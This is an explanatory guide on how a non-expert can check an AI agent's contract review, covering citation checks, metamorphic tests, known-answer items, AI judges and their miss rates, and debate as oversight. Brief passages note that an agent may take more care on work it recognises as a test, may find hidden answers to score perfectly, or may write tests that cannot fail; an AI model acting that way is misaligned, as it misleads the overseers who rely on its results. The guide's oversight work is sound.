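The firm required the agent to quote a clause for every contract. A simple program can check all 400 quotations in seconds by searching each file for the quoted words, although a badly scanned page may cause a false alarm. A person then has to judge whether each clause supports the answer.

Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government is a good example of what such checks can find. The federal employment department had paid the consulting firm about A$440,000 to review the IT system behind automated welfare penalties. According to Associated Press (2025), Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in the 237-page report. The first one he noticed was a book attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book and thought its title sounded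 preposterous.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations learned of the problem from a journalist, whose list of errors is in correspondence the department later released. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes other errors. Finding most of these errors required no legal training.

| Flaw in the report | What would have exposed it |
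|---|---|
| Two books by Crawford that don't exist | A library catalogue, or an e-mail to her |
| A law journal article that apparently doesn't exist, with volume and page numbers | The contents page of that issue |
| A quotation from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judgment, which don't exist | Opening the judgment |
| A real article under the wrong title | The contents page of that issue |
| The same article cited for a point it allegedly doesn't support | Reading the article and following its argument |
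| Any mistake in the analysis of the IT system | Review by a specialist |

Rudge spotted the invented book at once because he knew the field. A department employee would have taken longer, but could have found it by looking up every reference.

According to the department's letter, Deloitte had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and confirmed that these tools had probably contributed to the errors. The department had also agreed to the use of AI to analyse the system's code. The department demanded that Deloitte return the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and Deloitte agreed.

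Deloitte maintained that its corrections didn't affect the findings. Rudge told Tadros and Karp that nobody could trust the recommendations, because an AI had done the core analysis. The invented references show that nobody had checked the citations properly, which is a reason to examine the rest of the report. They don't settle the dispute, because the accuracy of a report's footnotes doesn't establish whether its analysis of computer code is sound.

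Rudge also told The Guardian that Deloitte's corrected report replaced single invented references with five or more new ones, according to Infinity Compliance's *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*. He took this as a sign that the original claim had not rested on any particular evidence. An operator can check whether an agent responds to a bad citation by supplying several others and leaving the claim unchanged. If it does, it may have found the sources to fit the claim.

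Work with perfect references can still contain serious mistakes. An opinion article in Observer calls invented sources the easiest failures to catch and lists flaws in business research that involve no invented facts, such as surveying the wrong customers or presenting forty people as a market segment. In the contract example, the agent might quote a renewal clause accurately but not mention a law that limits when such clauses are enforceable. The employee would find the quotation in the contract and have no reason to look further.

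### Checking the end state

Barr and colleagues say a tester can observe the state of a database as well as a program's output. When a task is supposed to change something, the state is often better evidence than the output. The firm wanted 18 contracts to end, so the employee can sign in to a supplier's customer portal and see whether the contract shows an end date or still a renewal date.

This test could expose the notice that went to an account manager instead of the registered office, if the supplier never acted on it. The employee wouldn't know why the notice had failed, but would know to ask. A portal that shows the contract as ending is weaker evidence, because the supplier may correct its records later. The 338 contracts that the agent left alone have no end state to inspect.

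### Changing the input in a way whose effect is known

You don't need to know the square of 7,391 to find a fault in a program that gives a different answer for −7,391. A test of this kind, which compares the answers to related inputs instead of checking any one answer, is called a *metamorphic test*. It has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where x₁ and x₂ are two inputs, f gives the output for each, Rᵢ is the relation between the inputs, and Rₒ is the relation that must then hold between the outputs. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, recommends the method for software built on language models because the people testing it usually have no set of correct answers.

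The employee can try this on copies of a few contracts, with the agent's permission to send messages switched off.

| Change to the copy | What should happen | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the supplier throughout | Same answer, same clause | The agent mixed up two contracts or relied on the name |
| Move the renewal clause to the last page | Same answer, new page number | The agent overlooks text near the end |
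| Shorten the notice period from 90 days to 60 | The deadline moves 30 days later | The agent didn't use the period in the contract |
| Delete the only renewal clause | The contract no longer renews | The agent assumes the usual terms |

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how well such tests work. They collected 191 relations from earlier research, implemented 36 of them, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 and Hermes 2. The tasks included answering questions about a text and judging whether one statement follows from another. The researchers had the correct answers to the original inputs, so they could see what the tests missed.

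In about 27% of the tests, the model's original answer was wrong but the expected relation held. In another 10%, the answer was wrong and the relation failed, so a single metamorphic test flagged only about 10 in every 37 wrong answers. Cho and colleagues explain that a wrong answer to the original input often leads to a similarly wrong answer to the changed one. For example, an agent that thinks "evergreen" in a contract refers to plants will still think so after you rename the supplier.

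The tests also found faults that checking only the original answers would have missed. In about 11% of cases the original answer was right but the relation failed, often because the model got the changed input wrong. For the firm, such a failure would mean that the agent might misread a similar contract elsewhere in the folder, even though it got this one right.

Cho and colleagues examined 967 failures by hand and judged 62% to be genuine faults. Some of the rest came from changes that altered too much, such as a misspelling that turned "capital" into "apitpul". Others came from errors in comparing answers, for example when the software didn't recognise that two differently worded answers both meant "unknown". Comparison errors did not arise in the task with three fixed answers, so the firm can avoid many of them by asking for "renews", "does not renew" or "unclear" instead of a paragraph.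 The models tested are old, so the rates may differ for current ones.

Predicting how a change to the input should affect the output can itself require expertise. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example that replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change whether a program classes a sentence as positive or negative. Cho and colleagues point out that replacing "great" with "superb" may still raise a sentiment score. The problem is worse with contracts, because a layperson might swap "terminate" for "expire" without realising that a lawyer can read them differently. Names, dates and the order of clauses are safer to change. Even deleting a renewal clause can mislead the tester if the contract's general terms contain another.

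### Running the task again

The employee can also give the same 400 contracts to the agent in a fresh session and compare the two lists. If the answers for a contract differ, at least one is wrong, so that contract is worth checking.

Agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose the agent misclassifies 20 of the 400 contracts in each run. If these errors were random slips, you would expect only one contract to be wrong in both runs (0.05 × 0.05 × 400 = 1). But if 16 of them came from a type of clause that the agent always misreads, the second run would repeat those 16. The employee would see about eight disagreements, caused by the four slips in each run, and about 392 matching answers, including the 16 repeated errors.

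Cho and colleagues found signs that a language model's mistakes can recur from run to run. They reran about 99,000 failed tests nine times each. Of these, 62% failed in most of the ten runs and 28% failed in all ten. Some of the failures were false alarms, but the figures are evidence against treating a model's mistakes as bad luck that another run would fix. Using a different model for the second run reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because models can share a misunderstanding.

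### Results that carry their own proof

Some results come with evidence that lets the user check whether they are correct. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that take an input x and return an output y and a *certificate* w, an easily checked proof that y is right for x. The user, or a small checking program, examines x, y and w to decide whether to accept the answer.

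One of their examples amounts to asking whether a group of guests can be seated at two tables so that nobody sits with someone they dislike. If a program answers yes, the certificate is a seating plan, and you check it by looking at who sits together. If it answers no, the certificate could be three guests who all dislike one another, since two of them would have to share a table. A longer ring of guests also works if each dislikes the next and their number is odd. To check the answer, you need to see that this ring makes the seating impossible, but you don't need to know how the program found it or why every impossible seating problem contains one.

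The check must be simple, and McConnell and colleagues stress that the user must also understand why the certificate proves the answer. When both conditions hold, the user can rely on a program "beyond the competence of the user to understand". A fault in the program no longer matters much, because the user rejects any answer whose certificate fails. This is safer than trusting software because it has a long record of use. *How to Trust the Output of Your Program*, from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, mentions an error in a widely used algorithm library that was found only after years of intensive use.

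McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred such algorithms, mostly for well-defined mathematical problems. Contract review has only partial equivalents. If you have the end date and notice period, you can easily check the agent's deadline with a calendar. A quoted renewal clause is good evidence that a contract renews, although a later amendment could have removed it. If a contract doesn't renew, no single passage can provide similar evidence of that.

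A proof can also rest on assumptions that don't hold in practice. In *Automation and Validation*, John D. Cook recalls collision-avoidance software with a formal proof of correctness. The proof assumed that two objects were flying at constant speed and at the same altitude, and he notes that the software would be unnecessary if objects always flew that way. Likewise, the deadline calculation can have correct arithmetic but start from the wrong day.

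### Known-answer items

The oracle problem doesn't arise for a contract whose terms the firm already knows, so the firm can use that contract as a *known-answer item*, a case whose right answer is known in advance and which is placed in the work to measure the agent. Such items are scarce because, as the Max Planck Institute points out, nobody would need the program if correct answers were easy to find.

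Most organisations still have a few cases where they know the right answer. The firm may have contracts that a lawyer reviewed during an old dispute, or that it knows renewed because it received an invoice. It can also make test cases by inserting a plain sentence into a copy of a contract, such as "This agreement ends on 31 December and will not renew." These tend to be easier, so the agent probably scores higher on them than it would on real contracts.

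Suppose the firm knows the terms of ten contracts and the agent gets nine right (again, the figures are invented). It is tempting to conclude that the agent is 90% accurate. But if the agent classifies each contract correctly with probability p, the chance of getting at least nine out of ten is

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

For p = 0.7, this probability is about 15%, so an agent that would misclassify 120 of the 400 contracts has a fair chance of doing this well. An agent that is right 99% of the time would miss at least one of the ten about 10% of the time. The 95% confidence interval, a standard range of accuracies compatible with the result, runs from about 55% to 99.7%, which means between one and about 178 errors on 400 contracts.

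A score of ten out of ten would also prove little, because an error rate as high as 26% would still be plausible. To rule out an error rate above 5% with the same confidence, the firm would need to check 59 items and find no mistakes, and those items would have to resemble the other contracts.

The mix of items matters as well as the number. If only one of the ten contracts renews, an agent that answers "does not renew" every time also scores nine. The firm should include contracts that renew and contracts that don't, and count the errors on each kind separately, because missing a renewal costs it another year's fees. It can also use these items to measure how many errors a checker catches, which it needs to know to correct the checker's count.

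The one wrong answer may be more useful than the score, because ten items are too few to estimate the error rate. The wrong answer can reveal a kind of error that the employee didn't know existed. For example, if the agent missed a renewal clause because it was in separate general terms, the employee can search the folder for every contract that refers to general terms and check those first.

All of this depends on the agent treating the test items like any others. A file called "test_03" would reveal the test, as would ten contracts added to the folder on the same afternoon, and an agent that recognises a test may take more care with it. The agent may also be able to find the answers, for example in a lawyer's old memo or a spreadsheet of renewal dates, and could then score ten out of ten without reading a contract properly. The employee should scatter the test items among the others, give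 them ordinary names and move the answers somewhere the agent can't open.

Published sample contracts are also a weaker test because a model may have seen them and their explanations in training. Cho and colleagues suspected something similar when they badly garbled a text from a public dataset and models sometimes still answered too well. A model is less likely to have seen contracts from the firm's own files.

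### Tests written by the agent itself

An agent may report that its work passed every test it ran. These tests can catch slips, but they are not the independent evidence that Wang and colleagues say a user needs.

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measures how good such tests are for software. The researchers gave agents detailed written requirements for 165 programs and asked them to write tests. They also prepared faulty copies of each program, 74 on average, that each broke a single requirement. They then counted how many of the agents' tests the correct program passed and how many faulty copies the tests caught.

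Of the tests written by the best agent, running Claude Opus 5, 96.1% were valid, meaning the correct program passed them. Those tests caught only 55.5% of the faulty copies. GPT-6 Astra's tests caught 50.1%, and the other four models' tests caught less than 40%. A user who saw hundreds of valid tests pass would have little idea that the tests could miss nearly half of these faults.

The agents mostly tested the main function and left out unusual combinations of inputs. In one program, a search command was required to accept several files. The faulty copy ignored the second file, and one agent missed this because it had tested with only one. In another case, the program produced a script for the wrong system, but the test only checked that the script was long and mentioned some commands. For the contracts, an agent might similarly test its method on a contract with one renewal clause but never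 on one with two that conflict.

Using several models didn't help much. Claude Opus 5 alone caught 54% of all the faulty copies, and adding two other models' tests raised this to 59%. Clearer requirements made more difference. On 30 of the projects, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 25.5% of the faults working from the researchers' detailed requirements and 4.0% working from the developers' own documentation. The firm's instruction to its agent is much shorter than either.

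These were artificial faults in command-line programs, so the rates don't transfer to contract review. They may also overstate how well agents catch their own misunderstandings, because the agents were looking for faults that somebody else had planted.

The number of tests an agent writes doesn't show whether its work is correct either, as *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) argues. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied agents trying to fix 500 reported software problems. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files for 2.4% of the problems and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show what testing contributes. The researchers therefore told four models to write more or fewer tests, and found no statistically significant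 change in the number of problems solved.

Many of the files did little testing. They contained more statements that print a value than assertions, which make a test fail when a condition isn't met. A file that only prints values can run without an error even if the values are wrong, so "all tests ran successfully" may mean only that the files had no checks that could fail.

The employee can use Egashira and colleagues' method to check whether the agent's tests can fail. If the agent has saved its tests as a program, the employee can copy the finished list, change a renewal date, move one contract to the wrong category and replace a quoted clause with one from another supplier, then run the tests on the altered copy without telling the agent. If the tests miss all of these changes, they provide very little evidence about the real list. Catching them shows that the tests can detect at least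 those kinds of error, though the employee can only plant errors they already know about.

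## Using a second AI system as the checker

The firm can't easily write a program that decides whether a clause renews a contract, but it can give the clause and the agent's answer to another language model and ask whether the answer is right. A model that evaluates another system's work is an *AI judge*, which researchers often call "LLM-as-a-judge". It can get through 400 contracts as fast as the agent did, and nobody has to list every possible error beforehand. But when a verdict takes expertise to assess, the employee can't assess the judge's any better than the agent's, so they need to know how many errors the judge catches before they can rely on it.

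### Setting up an AI judge

For each contract, the judge receives the firm's instruction, the text of the contract, the agent's entry and perhaps a scoring guide, such as the lawyer's checklist. It returns a verdict, such as "correct", "wrong" or "can't tell", and usually a reason. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and divided the process into defining the task and the guide, configuring the judge, and comparing its verdicts with those of experts, a step that a firm without experts will be tempted to skip.

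Li and colleagues also list known biases. A judge may prefer the first of two answers, a longer answer, a fluent answer with weak reasoning, or an answer from a related model. Hiding which model did the work, changing the order of the answers and repeating the judgement can reduce these biases.

The employee also has to decide whether to give the judge the run record. Without it, the judge can assess the wording of a notice but not whether the agent sent it. Giving the judge everything can also cause problems. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that a model judging an agent that operates websites struggles to find the evidence among too many screenshots, but may never see it if given only the last few. Their system picks the most relevant screenshots for each item in its scoring guide. For the contracts, the employee could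 give the judge the log entries for one contract at a time.

If a model writes the scoring guide, it should work from the instruction alone. Rosset and colleagues found that a model that wrote and applied the guide in one step fitted the criteria to whatever the agent had done. Models also added requirements nobody had asked for, so the employee should read the guide before using it.

Like the acceptance conditions, the judge's verdicts should each cover a single claim. FaithDetector, the system that compares reports with logs, did much better when it judged claims one at a time than when it was simply asked to find false ones.

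### How many errors judges miss

An AI judge that approves nearly everything can look accurate when most entries are right, just as a human reader can. According to *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), researchers almost always report how often a judge agrees with people, not what share of the errors it catches.

One study measured the share of problems caught by an automatic judge built into an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A program generated test conversations with the agent, and human reviewers read them in full. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring problems, and the judge had caught two of them (22%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 55%). In another batch, the judge passed all 100 conversations, although the reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

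Much of this failure came from how the developers had connected the judge to the check. The judge noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the customer's cart or the confirmation of an order, but the scoring guide covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalisation. The judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The pass-or-fail check never used the scores or the notes, and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't reply or broke a fixed rule.

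The researchers sorted these notes by keyword, so the figures don't show how many of the suspected faults were real. Still, reading the notes would have given far more warning than looking at the pass rate. The contract firm should read the judge's reasons as well as the verdicts, and the scoring guide should have a category for problems that fit nowhere else.

The AI judge checking the coffee-ordering agent did better with faults visible in a single message, such as a reply in the wrong language, than with faults that appear only when you compare several messages. In one test of the second kind, a customer with dairy items in the cart mentions a dairy allergy, then asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. Similarly, an AI judge that sees only one contract file at a time can't detect that an amendment in another file has replaced the renewal clause.

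Judges can also miss faults that a simple program would catch. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026), AI agents change a computer network's settings, and a separate system collects evidence from the routers to show whether the change worked. The researchers took six sound sets of evidence and made four faulty versions of each: one with outdated data, one that attributed output to a command not on the agreed list, one with a reading that a later reading contradicted, and one that presented a summary as raw output.

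Two AI verifiers, running on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, accepted all 24 altered dossiers. Each checked every dossier three times and reached the same verdict each time, so repeating the question would not have exposed the problem. A rule-based checker rejected all 24 and accepted the six sound ones.

The comparison favours the rules because the researchers wrote them for exactly these four faults. The rules would probably miss a fifth kind. The practical lesson is to use a program for any fault you can define exactly. For example, a program can check that a quoted clause comes from the newest version of the contract if the files have reliable dates. The researchers found no evidence that an AI judge is more useful for faults that no rule describes.

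### Agreement with professionals

Medicine has the most evidence on how AI judges compare with professionals. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 studies. Agreement with experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation tasks and from 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. The studies measured agreement with different statistics, so these figures are not percentages of correct verdicts.

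Physicians disagree about the complex cases too. In HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by physicians, agreement between a model and a physician ranged from 0.57 to 0.71, and agreement between two physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73. A low agreement score for a judge may therefore mean that the question has no settled answer. In that case, the operator can't rely on either the judge or a single expert to settle whether the work is right.

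Thirteen of the 49 studies used no human experts to validate the judge, and 36 did not test for bias. The review warns about using a judge from the same model family as the system it evaluates. If both lack the same piece of medical knowledge, the judge will approve the resulting error, and their agreement will look like an accurate evaluation.

Omissions are particularly hard for AI judges. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether answers to patients' questions left out information that a patient needed to make a safe decision. The judges' AUC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen complete answer a better score than a randomly chosen incomplete one, was between 0.49 and 0.66. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers using the judges' scores, clinicians would have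 had to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, about as many as if they had picked answers at random.

One judge caught every incomplete answer in one of the two datasets, but only by flagging nearly every answer, which shows why a catch rate means little without the false alarm rate.

An AI judge could also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing only 24.6% of the time. In one case, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the patient's abdomen, while the judge marked the answer down for lacking advice on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. An operator who added only that advice would still have left out the warning.

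These results have limits. For one dataset, GPT-4.1 applied the physicians' criteria to decide which answers were incomplete, so the judges were measured partly against an AI system's judgment. The strongest of the three judges was GPT-5 Mini, and current models may do better.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik on the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public procurement. All three failed the part that requires candidates to write a judgment on a case, and the marks from AI judges often diverged from those of the official examiners. Newer models may mark more accurately, but Karp and colleagues point out that legal work has to be right every time, not just on average.

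### Judges built for the job

A carefully designed AI judge can do much better than a model simply asked for its opinion. Rosset and colleagues built the Universal Verifier to check agents that shop, book and search on websites. It writes a scoring guide, checks each item against the relevant screenshots, gives the screenshots precedence over the agent's claims, and separately checks for things the user didn't ask for, such as an unwanted warranty.

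They compared it with two existing judges, WebVoyager and WebJudge, on two sets of runs that people had marked as successes or failures. In the table, a failed run counts as the error to catch.

| Judge | Model | Catch rate, 140 in-house runs | False alarm rate, in-house | Catch rate, 106 outside runs | False alarm rate, outside |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 55% | 24% | 40% | 12% |
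| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 90% | 44% | 72% | 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 78% | 33% | 60% | 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 93% | 57% | 74% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 99% | 32% | 92% | 31% |

The 92% is the better guide to the system's performance elsewhere, because Rosset and colleagues used the in-house runs while developing it. With a newer model, the older judges caught more failures but also rejected more good work. Using the same model, the Universal Verifier caught more failures than either of them but rejected almost a third of the successful runs.

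That rate of false alarms may be acceptable. If, for example, 20 of the firm's 400 entries were wrong, a judge with the rates from the outside runs would flag about 18 of them, along with about 118 correct ones. Reading those 136 contracts would be tedious, but it would take about a third as long as reading all 400.

Human reviewers changed 16.6% of their judgements after seeing the verifier's reasoning, nearly all from success to failure, because it had pointed out a failure they had missed. But ordinary people can judge whether an agent bought the right face wash, so the study doesn't show how well such a verifier would find errors that only a lawyer would recognise.

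One way to supply the missing expertise is to give the judge the standards that professionals use. GLEAN, the system in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification* (Zhang, Seedat and colleagues, 2026), checks an agent that diagnoses three abdominal diseases from hospital records. It finds clinical guidelines for the agent's diagnosis, and a language model then rates how well each step of the agent's work fits them. With one guideline, GLEAN combines the ratings as

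S = Σ β^(T − t) × log(s_t / (1 − s_t))

where s_t is the rating of step t, between 0 and 1, and T is the last step. A rating of 0.5 adds nothing, while 0.9 adds about 2.2 and 0.1 subtracts as much, before weighting. The researchers set β to 0.5, so each step counts half as much as the one after it. A statistical model fitted to 100 cases with known outcomes then turns S into a probability that the diagnosis is right.

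With three guidelines per diagnosis, GLEAN's AUC was between 0.89 and 0.98, depending on the disease and the model. An ordinary AI judge scored between 0.64 and 0.82. A model that was given the guideline and asked whether the diagnosis was right, without the step-by-step scoring, scored between 0.76 and 0.86.

Results also improved with more detailed guidelines. In a test with one guideline per case, the AUC was 0.63 with a blank guideline, 0.76 with a short abstract and 0.86 with the detailed text. The contract firm doesn't have 100 cases with known outcomes, but it can give its judge the full text of a professional body's guidance for the right country. The medical results come from two small open models and three diseases, so the numbers may not hold for contracts. The researchers also warn that guidelines can be flawed or out of date.

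### Agent-as-a-Verifier: a verdict with evidence attached

A judge can also run checks itself and report what it finds. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among six roles, all played by language models. One role breaks the agent's work into claims. Another works out what must be true for the result to be acceptable. When it sets requirements for the final result, it sees only the task and some facts about the starting state, so the agent's account can't influence it. A critic then looks for requirements that are missing or too strict. The remaining roles propose a way to check each requirement, carry out the check, and review whether the evidence is good enough.

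An ordinary program, not a model, calculates the final verdict by applying fixed rules to the reviewed evidence. A check that crashes or can't run never counts as a pass. If all the evidence for a result comes from the record of the agent's actions and none from the delivered files, the result stays "unverified". The user receives a certificate that lists the claims, the checks and their outcomes.

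In one case, an agent wrote a fast program for a matrix calculation. The program passed the official tests, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs and found one where the answer did not satisfy the equation stated in the task. Its certificate included that input and both sides of the equation. A user can repeat the calculation and see that the sides differ without understanding why the program fails.

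Sun and colleagues tested the system on 36 computing tasks, each with five attempts, some successful and some failed. It ranked a successful attempt first for 30 tasks, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model but only scored the written record. Ties for first place counted in the system's favour if any of the tied attempts had succeeded, which probably helps a system with only a few possible verdicts. The test also involved picking the best of five attempts rather than deciding whether a single one was acceptable, so it doesn't measure how often the system would catch a failed attempt.

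In two of the six misses, the verifier approved failed work because it had checked the result against files the agent itself had produced. In two others, it rejected the only good attempt because it read the task too literally. The last two depended on checks it could not run. Sun and colleagues repeated some of the tasks with a stronger model, which fixed some errors. In one case, though, both models treated a database the agent had repaired as proof that the repair was right. The contract firm would face the same risk if a verifier checked the list of 62 against the agent's own spreadsheet of renewal dates.

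Checking one attempt took tens of minutes, while the scoring judge took seconds per comparison. If each contract took 20 minutes, checking 400 one at a time would take more than five days. The firm could reserve this kind of verification for the 18 notices.

### Different models make the same mistakes

A second judge can catch what the first one missed only if the two make different mistakes. Language models often make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text and often go through similar training.

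*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened more often when the models shared a developer or a base architecture, and when both were accurate overall. The two best models available may therefore be less independent than you would expect.

Several studies from 2026 estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. A common formula is

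n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, each judge counts fully. If ρ is 1, they all fail on the same items and the whole panel is worth one judge. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) and *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns product data for online shops, both apply this formula. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation for a panel of ten.

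| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | about 3.5 |

Adding more judges soon stops helping. With a correlation of 0.36, the formula's result never exceeds 1/0.36, or about 2.8, however large the panel is. Unanimous verdicts can also be wrong. In the first study, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average.

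A judge from another developer is still the better choice. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, two judges from the same family are equivalent to 1.3 independent judges, and two from different families are equivalent to 1.5. The full panel also did better than any single judge, so the extra votes helped.

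But models from different developers can still make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found an even stronger dependence between the errors of accurate frontier models, including those from different providers. When they used panels of judges to compare AI systems, ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better in up to 28% of comparisons where a proper analysis found no such difference.

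Using a different kind of software as the checker may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge, called a decision model, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. This may be because the judges shared training, because they all read the scoring guide too literally, or because the human markers followed unwritten conventions. Clearer instructions would help with the unwritten conventions but not with gaps in what the models know.

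So when the judges agree on an entry, the firm has only weak evidence that the entry is right, just as when two runs of the agent agree. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing the judges on a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes they share, before using the panel on new material.

### Correcting the judge's count

A judge's count of errors is usually wrong because the judge misses some errors and flags some correct entries. If you know roughly how often each happens, you can correct the count. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Catching One in Five* applies it to AI judges.

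The firm first needs to test its judge on items with known answers, including some with deliberate errors. In this invented case, the judge catches 8 of 20 known errors (40%) and flags 2% of the correct items. It then flags 28 of the agent's 400 entries (7%).

The flagged entries are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

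Solving this for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For the contracts, this is (0.07 − 0.02) / (0.40 − 0.02) = 0.13, so about 13% of the entries, or 53 contracts, contain an error. As a check, the judge would catch 40% of the 53, which is 21, and wrongly flag 2% of the other 347, which is 7, adding up to the 28 it flagged.

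If the employee corrects the flagged entries and accepts the rest, about 32 errors will remain among the 372 contracts that the judge passed. The statistical correction estimates how many errors remain but doesn't show which contracts contain them.

The estimate of 53 is also much less certain than it looks. Catching 8 of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64% for the true catch rate. The table shows how the estimate changes when one of the two rates changes.

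| Catch rate | False alarm rate | Estimated error rate | Contracts with an error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 63.9% | 2% | 8% | 32 |
| 40.0% | 2% | 13% | 53 |
| 19.1% | 2% | 29% | 117 |
| 40.0% | 0% | 18% | 70 |
| 40.0% | 5% | 6% | 23 |

The uncertainty in the catch rate alone gives a range of roughly 8% to 29%. The false alarm rate is also uncertain. If the firm measured the 2% rate on 50 correct items, the judge raised one false alarm, and the real rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 11%. If it is 7% or higher, false alarms alone could account for everything the judge flagged, and the formula gives zero or a negative number.

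The formula also fails when the judge flags nothing. With the rates above, it would give an impossible error rate of −5%. *Catching One in Five* makes this point about the batch in which the automatic check passed all 100 conversations despite 23 confirmed defects. No correction could have recovered those defects from a count of zero. The formula also doesn't work for a judge that flags right and wrong entries equally often, because it would then divide by zero. Some of the medical judges came close to this.

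As with the items used to test the agent, the known errors have to resemble the real ones. If the employee plants only errors that are easy to catch, such as wrong dates and names, the measured catch rate will be too high and the estimated number of errors too low.

The firm should also measure both rates per contract, because it counts flags that way. When the coffee-brand researchers illustrated the correction, they used a flagged rate of 10% and a catch rate of around 20% to estimate that about half the conversations had a defect. They call this only a rough indication, because they measured the catch rate per recurring problem, not per conversation, and assumed the false alarm rate.

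Testing the judge on more known errors would narrow the range. If it caught 80 of 200, the catch rate would still be 40%, but the estimate would run from about 11% to 16%, assuming the false alarm rate really is 2%. A small firm is unlikely to have 200 realistic known errors, and producing them would take someone who can read contracts.

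## Letting AI systems argue before a non-expert

The employee can have AI systems argue about the work and then decide for themselves, instead of getting a verdict from an AI judge. Researchers study this as part of *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor. Most of them want better feedback for training AI models, but a firm deciding whether to accept a contract list it can't judge has much the same problem.

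### Critique, consultancy and debate

In a *critique*, an AI system looks for faults in a piece of work, and a person or another model judges whether the faults are real. In *consultancy*, an AI adviser argues for one answer, and the judge may question the adviser. In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge picks one. An employee who asks the agent "Are you sure?" and reads its defence is using consultancy.

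Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). An argument for a false conclusion must have a flaw, either a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. The opposing debater gains by pointing to that flaw, and the judge then has to examine that one point instead of the whole argument. A dishonest debater can attack a true answer, but the other side can reply. The proposal rests on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie.

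In the invented contract example, the employee had no reason to question the notice sent to the account manager instead of the supplier's registered office. In a debate about whether that notice is valid, the side arguing that it isn't has a reason to find and quote the contract's address clause. The employee can then open the contract and compare the address it requires with the one the notice was sent to. Debate could therefore reveal a problem the employee didn't know to ask about.

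### The first experiments

Bowman and colleagues (2022) studied whether AI models could help non-experts answer questions more as experts would. Michael and colleagues (2023) tested debate on questions about a text that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer. Many of the errors in consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters in the same kind of test. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

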